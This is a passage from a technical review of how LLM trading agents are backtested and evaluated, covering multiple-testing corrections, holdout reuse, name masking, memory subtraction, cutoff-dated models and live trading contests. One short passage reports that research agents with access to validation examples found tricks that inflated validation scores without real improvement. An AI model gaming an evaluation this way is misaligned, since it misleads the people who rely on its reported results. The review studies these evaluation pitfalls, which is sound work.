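Combining trials causes a more serious problem. Suppose an agent tests 100 unrelated, worthless signals over one year, keeps the 50 or so that made money, and trades them all in equal amounts. The kept signals are on average 0.8 standard errors above zero. Their gains add up while their ups and downs partly cancel, so the combination has a t-statistic of about 0.8 × √50 = 5.6, whereas the best single signal would average only 2.5. The deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.99 even though the agent correctly logged all 101 trials.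 PBO would also be close to zero, because the agent used the whole record to choose the signals. An agent that improves a strategy one rule at a time may be doing much the same thing.

### Opening the holdout once

Testing on data not used in the search would expose such a combination, so Zhang's system strictly protects its holdout. The language model can only fill in a form using a fixed vocabulary, with entries such as a time of day, a condition on recent prices and one of two kinds of option trade. Trusted code handles everything else and rejects near-copies of earlier ideas, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 different ideas.

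Each record in the ledger includes a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from that previous record's contents. If someone changes or deletes an old record, the hashes no longer match. At most three strategies move from the discovery data to the validation data. The system writes a permanent receipt before it opens the holdout, so the holdout counts as used even if the program then crashes.

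The system's thirteenth run on one task produced a rule that sold insurance against same-day falls in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule traded on Mondays and Tuesdays if the premium exceeded 10% of the largest possible payout. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the discovery data and 3.34 on the validation data, but only 0.26 on the holdout. It made a small profit there and met eight of the nine holdout criteria, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it.

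The drop of 3.1 in the Sharpe ratio from validation to holdout is not conclusive. Each period lasted about six months, so the difference between the two ratios has a standard error of about 2, and the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. The high validation ratio may have been luck, or the rule may be a decent strategy that performed badly for half a year. In either case, a validation ratio above 3 predicted the next six months poorly.

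A holdout also can't correct for a market that moves in one direction throughout. In another search, all four rules that passed discovery depended on the price change over the previous 20 days, but some bought after a fall and others after a rise. Opposite conditions worked equally well, so the profit came from owning the funds while they went up.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used a holdout and a full ledger to test whether models that read company news could predict stock returns. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses in advance, used a hash to freeze the plan and code, and kept the prices for January to July 2026 locked until the plan and code were frozen. The daily rank correlation between their main model's predictions and returns was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters. On the locked data it was 0.020, which was not statistically significant.

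The ledger included every filter, text format, model, baseline and strategy variant the researchers had compared, 545 trials in all. Many were not scored by Sharpe ratio, so the researchers used its theoretical variance. For 139 test days, this gives a standard error of 0.085 per day, so the daily hurdle of 0.26 is about 3.1 standard errors.

The best portfolio after costs had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.50, or 0.094 per day. Its deflated score is Φ((0.094 − 0.262) ÷ 0.085), or about 0.024. Even if this had been the only trial, the score would have been only about 0.87, and the portfolio would still have failed. It also held just one stock on each side on a handful of days. All the other main portfolios lost money after costs, so they could be rejected without counting trials.

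The ledger mattered more in the next stage, when the researchers had already opened the test data and looked for conditions under which the signal worked better, choosing them on the validation quarters. Some of the resulting strategies had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in the second quarter. Over 59 trading days, a ratio of 6.8 is about 3.3 standard errors above zero, roughly the average you would expect for the best of 1,000 worthless trials. This stage added 1,075 trials to the ledger. All these strategies lost money on the test data after costs.

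### Reusing a holdout

If a holdout can be opened only once, every new project needs new data. Market data accumulates slowly, so testers are tempted to reuse the old holdout.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that reusing holdout data can make a worthless predictor look accurate. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The attributes could not predict the labels, so every method had a true accuracy of 50%. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. On the reused holdout, the combination appeared to be over 63% accurate.

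That result came from hundreds of small chance effects adding up, as with the 50 combined signals. The number of trials alone wouldn't explain it. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the best of 10,000 independent guesses would average about 52%.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, such as how often a trading rule is right, the program does the following:

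1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred by random noise, it reports the training answer.
3. Otherwise it reports the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a rule is right on 56% of training days but only 51% of holdout days. Ignoring the noise in the threshold, the program reports about 51.8% and uses one unit of the budget. If the training figure had been 53%, the program would have reported 53%, and the analyst would have learned almost nothing about the holdout. This is why the holdout lasts much longer. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers added 20 attributes that predicted the label, the analyst still found a good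 classifier.

This protection makes the reported accuracy less precise. In the second example, the program overstated the rule's accuracy by two percentage points, and the difference between 50% and 52% may be a daily trading rule's entire edge. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. To check 100 rules chosen in advance to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all of them, a standard bound requires about 41,000 trading days, or 165 years. Thresholdout's guarantee needs even more, although the method worked in an experiment where Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof demands. The proof also assumes independent observations from a source that never changes, and market data don't meet those conditions.

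Reusing a test set doesn't always do so much damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. A bet on whether a price will go up or down has only two, so it gets little of this protection. In the paper's own stress tests, research agents had access to individual validation examples and were told to push the validation score as high as possible. They found tricks that stopped working without that access.

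### What strict tests throw away

A test that rejects nearly everything will also reject some good strategies. Zheng measured how many by simulating searches, each with 322 days of data and 40 strategies, five with a real edge and 35 with none. One selection method picked the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio. The other accepted a strategy only if it met four criteria, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. Each row below covers 400 searches.

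| Average t-statistic of a real edge | Highest Sharpe ratio was worthless | Strict method accepted a strategy | Accepted strategy was worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 40% in the first row comes from only about seven accepted strategies, so it means little. The next row is more informative. A t-statistic of 1.44 over 322 days corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, far better than Berkshire Hathaway's 0.79, yet the strict method accepted nothing in over 95% of searches. It made no mistakes in the roughly 19 cases where it did accept a strategy. Picking the highest Sharpe ratio was wrong 24% of the time, and a method with that error rate would have about a 0.5% chance of making 19 correct picks in a row. The strict method therefore does more than reject at random, but it rarely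 accepts anything when edges are modest.

It can also fail completely when applied to the wrong returns. In a version based on real Chinese fund prices, the market's daily volatility was about three times the strategies' own. The criteria rejected every strategy when they used total returns, including real edges with a t-statistic of 4.0. When they used returns above the market instead, they accepted a real edge in 98% of searches. A researcher who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that none of the strategies had an edge.

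Some papers do report successful agent searches. In *From Hypotheses to Factors* (2026), an agent looked for patterns in cryptocurrency returns under fixed rules for data and testing. The resulting portfolio had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.55 after a trading cost of 0.05%. But a version that weighted the tokens by market value did poorly, so the profit came mainly from small tokens, where large trades would move the price.

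The best way to give a modest edge a fair chance of being detected is to test fewer strategies. If researchers register a single hypothesis before seeing any results, the hurdle in the deflated Sharpe ratio is zero, and a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 7.5 years of data to score 0.95. If the same strategy were the best of 100 independent candidates whose results looked like chance, it would need about 48 years.

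*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try so many versions before registering one. It therefore recommends that they disclose how many prompts they explored, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. The argument responds to economists quoted in the paper, who see little benefit in registering an AI experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

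Disclosure doesn't correct for what the model has read. If a language model proposes a single rule for trading from 2010 to 2020, counting one trial is too generous, because the idea may come from accounts of what worked in those years. The lower bar is safest when researchers register the hypothesis before the test data exist. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* registered seven hypotheses this way on 29 October 2026. It will test them on at least three months of news published after the models' release, including the earnings season of early 2027.

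## Can hiding names or using models trained only on old text make past data usable?

Registering a test and waiting for new data keeps a model from trading on remembered outcomes, but a long test takes years. Researchers have looked for faster alternatives: hiding names and dates, weakening the model's memory while it answers, using models trained only on old text, and replacing the past with artificial markets. All four can reduce leakage, but none can yet show how a leading model would have traded through 2008 without hindsight.

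### What a blind run has to hide

In a blind run, share prices can reveal as much as the more obvious clues, tickers and dates. GPT-4o recalled some share prices almost exactly, so it might identify both the company and the date from an unaltered price.

Wang's rta-bench-1 therefore replaces tickers with aliases such as S01, dates with day numbers, and prices with an index that starts at 100. In headlines, it also masks company names and the best-known people and products, deletes years, and rescales per-share dollar amounts to the same index. If a stock starts at $80 and an analyst sets a target of $120, the agent sees 100 and 150.

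An agent's tools need the same protection. In KTD-Fin, a benchmark for Chinese stocks from *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), when an agent asks about "asset_0006", the software looks up the real stock, fetches its data, and puts the alias back before the agent sees the result.

Some clues to the period have to stay, because an agent can't trade without seeing how prices move. In early 2020 the US market lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, and rescaling prices to start at 100 leaves that pattern intact. A model could recognise the crash, remember the rebound, and buy at the bottom. Headlines about a new virus would make this easier.

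The agents in Wang's blind runs did not trade as if they remembered the rebound. On average they held 69% of their money in stocks at the February 2020 peak, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They may still have recognised the crash without acting on it, and Wang acknowledges that blind runs do not hide every clue.

### What KTD-Fin found

Zhu and colleagues ran ten models with names and dates hidden from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The agents could buy any stock in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, and saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. To find out where the returns came from, the researchers split each stock's daily return into

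return = common market return + sum of (style exposure × style return) + remainder

The nine styles included momentum and volatility. The remainder, weighted by the agent's holdings, is the alpha from picking stocks. The last three columns below are in percentage points.

| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
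| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | 36.9% | – | – | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

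Five of the ten agents beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from picking stocks, and by just 0.2 points. Market and style exposure more than explain the profits of the other four. As a group, the agents favoured volatile stocks that had recently moved a lot.

The three parts do not add up to the total return, probably because the split sums daily returns without compounding and averages over several runs, while the total is compounded and comes from the median run. The negative figures for stock picking also seem to include trading costs. The four worst agents traded 73 to 101 times the value of their portfolios per year. At KTD-Fin's rates, fees alone would have cost each of them roughly 17 to 23 points, or more if the turnover figure counts only one side of each trade. Excessive trading therefore contributed to their losses, along with poor stock picking.

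The researchers tested their mask by showing 200 masked samples to ten models and asking them to identify the stock and the date. The best model named the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for five random guesses among 300 stocks. No model got both the stock and the date (to within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. The mask therefore hid most identities, but an agent that follows the same aliases for two years sees far more than one sample, which could make the stocks easier to identify.

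### Do agents do better when they see names?

KTD-Fin's high returns all come from blind runs, in which names were hidden, so they can't show how much a model's memory of the past adds to returns. Zhu and colleagues compared named and blind runs for only one model, Step-3.5-Flash, made by StepFun, which employs several of them. With names visible, the model justified trades with facts that were not in the data it was given, such as calling the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader". With names hidden, it cited only price patterns.

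The change in reasoning barely affected returns. Over windows of about 43 trading days, the median return was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without. With no market data, the model still traded when given a list of tickers, losing 0.16%, but stayed in cash when given only aliases. Real names evidently prompted the model to trade, but there is no sign that it recalled which stocks would rise.

Wang's 43 pairs of named and blind runs gave a similar result across more models. Named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also had a higher beta in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average. The agents mostly held more stock when they saw real names, and significant alphas were no more common than in blind runs.

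GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 very well, but when Wang gave it market data and asked for 20-day forecasts, adding the real names lowered its score by 0.047, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The model apparently did not use what it remembered in this task. Other agents may do so, since hiding names removed nearly all of the Gemini-based agent's profit in Wang's earnings study.

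Profit in a blind test also doesn't prove that an agent has skill. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system in which four language-model agents score anonymous S&P 500 stocks and other software turns the scores into a portfolio. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.40 from January to August 2025, compared with 0.64 for a fund tracking the index. A Sharpe ratio measured over seven months has a standard error of about 1.3, so this lead is weak evidence. In a longer test that included 2024 and used slightly different settings, BlindTrade had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69, compared with 1.06 for the fund.

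Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they never ran BlindTrade with real names, so the effect of hiding them is unknown. When they shuffled the system's predictions among stocks, the predictive power disappeared. But shuffling would remove it whether it came from memory or skill, so this control can't distinguish between them.

### Subtracting the memory

Another approach lets the model see the name but tries to cancel what it remembers. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their version FinCAD. The probability of each possible next token depends on a score (higher means more likely), and FinCAD calculates these scores twice. One prompt contains the market data, while the other contains only the stock, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. It then combines them:

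adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α is the strength of the correction, not an investment return. Suppose "buy" scores 1 point higher than "sell" when the model sees the data, which gives a 73% chance of buying if those are the only options. When the model relies on memory alone, "buy" leads by 2 points. With α at 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the chance of buying falls to 50%. With α at 0.23, the lead is 0.77 and the chance is 68%.

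To choose a memory prompt, the method tries many instructions and keeps the one that best helps the model recall whether stocks rose or fell between 2005 and 2015. It sets α separately for each stock and date. If the model is optimistic about Nvidia on every date, it may just have a general bias toward the company, so α stays low. If its confidence varies by date and is unusually high for one quarter, it may have memorized that quarter, so α rises.

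The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much FinCAD changed the final account value for two of them. The five large companies are Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon.

| Model | Stocks | 2010–2020, before the cutoff | 2025, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Five large companies | −19.1% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | Pool Corporation (mid-sized) | +3.0% | +9.8% |
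| Phi-4 | Boston Beer (small) | −18.8% | +15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Five large companies | −45.4% | +1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pool Corporation | −26.7% | −9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Boston Beer | −0.9% | +10.2% |

For the large companies, the correction worked as intended. It was strong where the model could remember the outcome and almost absent where it couldn't. The results for the smaller companies are less reassuring, because the correction still changed their accounts from after the model's cutoff by 10% to 16%, even though the model had no outcomes to remember from that period.

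Lower returns before the cutoff also don't prove that FinCAD removed memory. Without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B earned less than a buy-and-hold investor on all five large stocks, so it is unclear how much the model gained from memory. Because these stocks rose enormously, any change that made the agent hold them less often would have cut its profit. On Nvidia, its final account fell from $1,089,000 to $237,000 with FinCAD, while buying and holding produced $1,379,000.

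Li and colleagues also tested whether a corrected backtest ranks models more accurately. Eleven models traded an S&P 500 fund, and the researchers compared the models' rankings for 2010–2020 with their rankings for 2025. The average rank correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. Hiding only tickers and company names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. Hiding only these identifiers may therefore make a backtest less informative. But FinCAD's improvement disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B, and each model ran only once per condition.

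FinCAD needs the scores for every possible token, which users of most commercial models can't get, so its effect on a leading model is unknown. It also adds a second calculation for every token and can damage a model's other abilities. With a fixed correction, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 21 percentage points. But among the other four models, Phi-4's average score across five general tests rose by 2.2 points, and the other three models' averages changed by less than 2 points.

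### Models trained only on old text

The most direct remedy is to use a model whose training text ends before the test begins. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which keeps out later text even when a page's own date is wrong. Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, all twelve would cost about $48,000.

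Teaching such a model to follow instructions creates another risk of leakage, because existing examples come from people and models with knowledge of later events. Yan and colleagues therefore built questions and answers from each year's own documents. Each answer could contain only words from its source, apart from basic words such as pronouns and conjunctions. Newer models chose the documents and wrote the questions, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of topics, but much less information can leak this way than through ordinary training text.

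To test for look-ahead bias, the researchers had the models judge 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. A portfolio based on the judgements had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model judged each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model judged them all. The return associated with a typical difference in judgement rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points between the two tests.

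Yan and colleagues also report a larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, from a regression that tests whether the 2024 model's judgements add anything to the older models'. This probably overstates the leakage. Two imperfect models will make different mistakes on the same headline, so a second model should add some information even if it has no memory of the outcome. The rise of 4.7 basis points is a better guide to the leakage, though the 2024 model may also be slightly better at interpreting headlines.

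Other model families trade off size and training cutoff differently. The PIT models have 4 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, which includes a version trained only on text up to 1999. That leaves more than two decades of later data for a clean test, but the model would be trading Apple in 2015 without any training text about smartphones. A yearly series avoids this by switching to a newer model each year, although the tester is then evaluating a sequence of models instead of one agent.

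The main objection is that testing a small model trained on old text gives little evidence about the much more capable agent someone wants to use. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 2024 DatedGPT scored about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It can sort headlines into good and bad, but it would not be expected to plan research, use tools and manage a portfolio as a leading model does. Yan and colleagues say they are not trying to replace such models. Their DatedGPT series is more useful for measuring how hindsight affects a simple task.

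### Look-Ahead-Bench and commercial models

A large model with an old cutoff would answer this objection, and the company PiT-Inference supposedly sells such models. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tested three of its Pitinf models, which have a stated cutoff of January 2020. The largest has more than 500 billion parameters. The agents traded five large technology stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

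| Model or strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Benhenda attributes the ordinary models' declines to look-ahead bias. Memory is a plausible cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate it, and the random strategy fell by 10.3 points even though it has no memory. Each agent made only about six monthly decisions per period. Pitinf-Small's steady results are also weak evidence of good reasoning, because an agent that simply held the five stocks would look just as steady.

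It is unclear whether Benhenda has a financial link to PiT-Inference, which is worth checking before relying on a comparison that favours PiT-Inference's products. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their training text to confirm the cutoff.

The same problem affects remedies that investment firms keep private. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system of 44 agents for allocating an institution's money, and concede that such systems "cannot be completely backtested". They use proprietary techniques to reduce look-ahead bias, and nobody outside the firm can judge how well those techniques work.

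### Artificial futures

A model can't remember a market that never existed. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FORESIGHT-9*, created nine possible futures that run from July 2026 to the end of 2035. One begins with a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, another with a disorderly fall in the yen. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios and set the level that each market should reach at the end of four or five stages. The software then fills in the daily prices:

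log price = straight line between the two levels + σ × (B(u) − (u ÷ T) × B(T))

B is a random walk, u is the number of days since the stage began, T is the stage's length, and σ sets the size of the daily moves. The bracket is zero on the first and last days, so the price moves randomly in between but always ends at the planned level.

Luo and colleagues tested two agent designs, each with two language models, in all nine futures, and also ranked the four combinations on real prices from 2020 to 2026. The combination that did best on past data came first in only one future, and the median rank correlation between past and future was −0.8. With only four items, a random ordering gives −0.8 or lower one time in six, so this is better evidence that the historical ranking was unreliable than that it tends to reverse in the future.

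A simple rule, splitting the money equally among 15 markets and restoring equal shares every ten trading days, beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. In one run, the agent's library of trading signals emptied and its holdings drifted towards equal shares, yet the agent still earned 86.3%.

However, the way the software builds prices favours the rebalancing rule. Suppose an investor puts $100 each into a stock and cash, and the stock falls by half and then recovers. Without trading, the investor ends with $200. If the investor instead splits the money equally again at the bottom, each half is worth $75, and the total reaches $225 when the stock doubles. In FORESIGHT-9 every random swing must reverse by the end of its stage, so the rule profits repeatedly. It earned 70.2% on average, compared with 22.0% for buying and holding the same markets. Luo and colleagues warn that the gap does not estimate what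 rebalancing earns in real markets.

The artificial markets also lack other features of real ones. Their daily moves do not reproduce the measured correlations between markets, so stocks may not fall together as they do in a panic. Trading volumes are derived from closing prices, so they add no information. No outside experts have checked whether the scenarios are plausible, and nobody knows how likely each one is. An agent that does well in all nine futures has shown some robustness, but its average return across them is not a forecast of its real return.

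### Comparing the remedies

The table covers only the remedies' effect on memory, not on luck or survivorship, and what a tester gives up to get it.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names, dates and price levels | Most direct recall of a company or date | Recognisable crashes, distinctive news and price patterns | Legitimate knowledge about companies; careful masking of every input and tool |
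| Subtracting memory with FinCAD | Some of the influence of remembered outcomes | Memories that its prompt fails to activate | Access to token scores, extra computing, possible damage to reasoning |
| Models trained only on old text | Outcomes after the cutoff, if the dates are right | Leaks through later tuning data or wrongly dated text | New training for every cutoff; so far, mostly small models unlike the agent of interest |
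| Artificial futures | Memory of the test outcomes | Biases built into the scenarios and price formula | Realistic correlations, news and trading volumes; any direct measure of past performance |

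## What do tests on new data show, and how long must they run?

The simplest way to prevent training-data leakage is to test an agent on events after its model's training cutoff. The tester can run a post-cutoff backtest, which replays the months since the cutoff, or a live test.

A post-cutoff backtest gives quick results that other researchers can repeat. But the stated cutoff may be wrong, a search tool may return pages from after the simulated date, and the tester may run many agents and report only the best. A live test rules out look-ahead bias completely, but each day happens only once, so a model released next year can't be tested live on the same days as today's models. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) therefore describes live results as impossible to replicate.

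*FinForesight* (2026) compares backtests with live tests on financial forecasts. Models often scored better on events from their training period than on later ones. Their scores on post-cutoff events came closer to their live scores when the researchers put stricter limits on what the models could retrieve. A careful post-cutoff backtest may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a live test, at least for forecasting.

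Good results on new data can still come from luck or market exposure. An agent that only holds stocks will make money in a month when stocks rise, and if twenty agents are tested, one will probably look impressive by chance in any month.

### Four tests from 2025

*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepFund, a live system in which nine models each managed $100,000 and could buy Berkshire Hathaway's five largest holdings, such as Apple and Coca-Cola. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade 20 large US stocks over a replayed four-month period, and averaged three runs of each model. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models live on 15 US stocks and ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models live on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies.

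The table shows the results for US stocks. The last column gives the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over such a short period.

| Test | Period | Agents' returns | Market or buy-and-hold return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | 17 March to 17 April (24 trading days) | −8.1% to +1.1% | −6.9% | 3.2 |
| StockBench | 3 March to 30 June (82 days) | −2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% | 1.7 |
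| LiveTradeBench | 18 August to 24 October (50 days) | +1.8% to +6.3% | not reported | 2.2 |
| AI-Trader | 1 October to 7 November (28 days) | −0.1% to +9.6% | +1.9% | 3.0 |

Only one of DeepFund's nine models made money, but the S&P 500 fell by 6.9% that month because of new US tariffs, and seven of the nine beat the index. The researchers took the losses as a sign of the models' limitations, but much of the result is explained by exposure to the market. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a beta of 0.64, so its expected loss was about 4.4%, and it lost 3.7%. Grok 3 mini, the one model that made money, had a beta of 0.42 and gained 1.1%, about 4 points more than its beta implies. If its returns had a yearly volatility of 15% apart from the market's, a 4-point lead over 24 days is less than one standard deviation, and the best of nine models is likely to have some lead by chance.

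StockBench reports in its abstract that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, but in its results section that most beat it. Eight of the 13 models earned more than the 0.4% from buying and holding, and all 13 had a smaller maximum loss along the way. But Chen and colleagues charged no trading costs, and the best model beat buying and holding by only 2.1 percentage points. In a separate test, the returns from three runs of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 20 stocks had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The same model ranked last from January to April 2025 and first from May to August.

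In LiveTradeBench, every model made money on stocks, but only four of the 21 beat the S&P 500, which rose by about 5% over the same weeks. The 21 Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. Because the models chose from the same 15 stocks, their returns were probably highly correlated. If the correlation was 0.9 and all the models were equally skilled, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 2.7 between the highest and lowest ratios, more than the actual gap of 2.0.

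The models' results on Polymarket had almost no correlation with their results on stocks. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket, where only four models made money. The low correlation may mean that the two markets require different skills, but two rankings determined mostly by luck would also be uncorrelated.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing, by replacing each agent's portfolio with the one it had chosen some days earlier. If an agent responds usefully to news, its older portfolios should do worse. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2 points. On stocks, a two-day delay barely changed returns, which rose by 0.03 points. The researchers conclude that the agents don't act randomly, which is probably true, but the agents' timing had no visible value on stocks.

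In AI-Trader, three of the six models beat a Nasdaq-100 fund, none beat the Chinese index, and one beat a cryptocurrency index that fell by 14%. Fan and colleagues infer that agents find it easier to outperform in highly liquid markets, but five weeks of results are weak evidence for this. One case study shows how much results depend on the period. On 10 October, DeepSeek-V3.1 read about new tariff threats, cut its technology stocks from about 99% to 70% of its portfolio, and avoided part of a sharp fall. It had made a similarly defensive move into banks and energy in China, but missed out when the market then rose.

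*PortBench* (2026) ran a more recent and even shorter round, testing six models in real time over the 12 trading days from 16 to 31 July 2026. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of 4.6.

### Two seasons with real money

The research lab nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money in Alpha Arena, a public contest that began on 18 October 2025. The models traded cryptocurrency perpetuals, which are futures contracts that never expire, with no human help. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) notes that trading with real money exposes agents to fees, execution problems and opponents that a simulated account can't reproduce.

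The contest ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI. Together, the six accounts lost 30% of their value. DeepSeek had led at one point with over $13,000, so the winner depended on the closing date.

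Season 1.5 moved to US stocks on 20 November with eight models, according to the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Aigazine reports that it ended on 3 December and that the models traded $320,000 in total. That makes 32 accounts at $10,000 each. The leading account, which belonged to xAI's Grok 4.20, finished with $14,673, a gain of about 47%. Grok 4.20 ran in four configurations, with names such as "Max Leverage" and "Monk Mode". Its combined gain was much lower, at 10% to 12%, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, which relied on a post on X.

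The best of 32 independent accounts with no skill would finish about two standard deviations above the average. Grok accounts took four of the top six places, which is better evidence of skill than a single win, but four versions of one model probably made similar bets during the same two weeks. The leaders of the first season did badly in the second. Shortly after the second season ended, Aigazine reported that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had about $5,950 each, a loss of 40%.

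### Thousands of agents in production

A much larger record comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their company, DX Research Group, ran two platforms on which customers set up their own agents. The record spans six months but covers only 90 days of trading because there was a gap between the platforms.

On the first platform, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. The platform charged a deliberately high fee of 2.3% on every trade, so these losses don't show much about the agents' judgement.

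The second platform provides better evidence. From 8 June to 15 August 2026, about 500 to 600 agents traded perpetual futures at live prices, mostly with pretend money. By 26 July they had lost $217,000 after a standard fee and $148,000 before fees. They closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because it covers only four days. The human sample came from a leaderboard and included only accounts holding $1,000 to $100,000, so it left out people who had lost nearly everything. The agents traded in paper accounts, where they paid no financing charges, unlike in real accounts, and their orders never moved the price.

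The strongest sign that luck determined the ranking is that agents' ranks in one period had almost no correlation (0.018) with their ranks in the next. No strategy type, prompt template or group of agents had a clearly positive return. Timing alone also affected results. In one pair of identical set-ups whose schedules differed by 15 minutes, one lost $88 and the other made $21. In another such pair, one made $17 and the other lost $38.

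Barton and colleagues also describe how checking a live test as it runs can mislead the tester. As data came in, one of their p-values rose from 0.0067 to 0.19, then fell to 0.028. Someone who stopped at the first value would have reported a discovery. The tester therefore needs to set an end date before the test begins.

### Exposure and alpha in rta-bench-1

Wang's rta-bench-1, which replays three US markets with 56 large stocks, separates luck, exposure and skill more thoroughly than the live tests do. Wang ran six models 91 times in total, with names shown or hidden and up to three random seeds. The agent could hold up to ten stocks, and every fifth trading day it saw prices, indicators and headlines published before the close.

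To split each run's return, Wang fitted a four-factor regression to its daily returns:

return above Treasury bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

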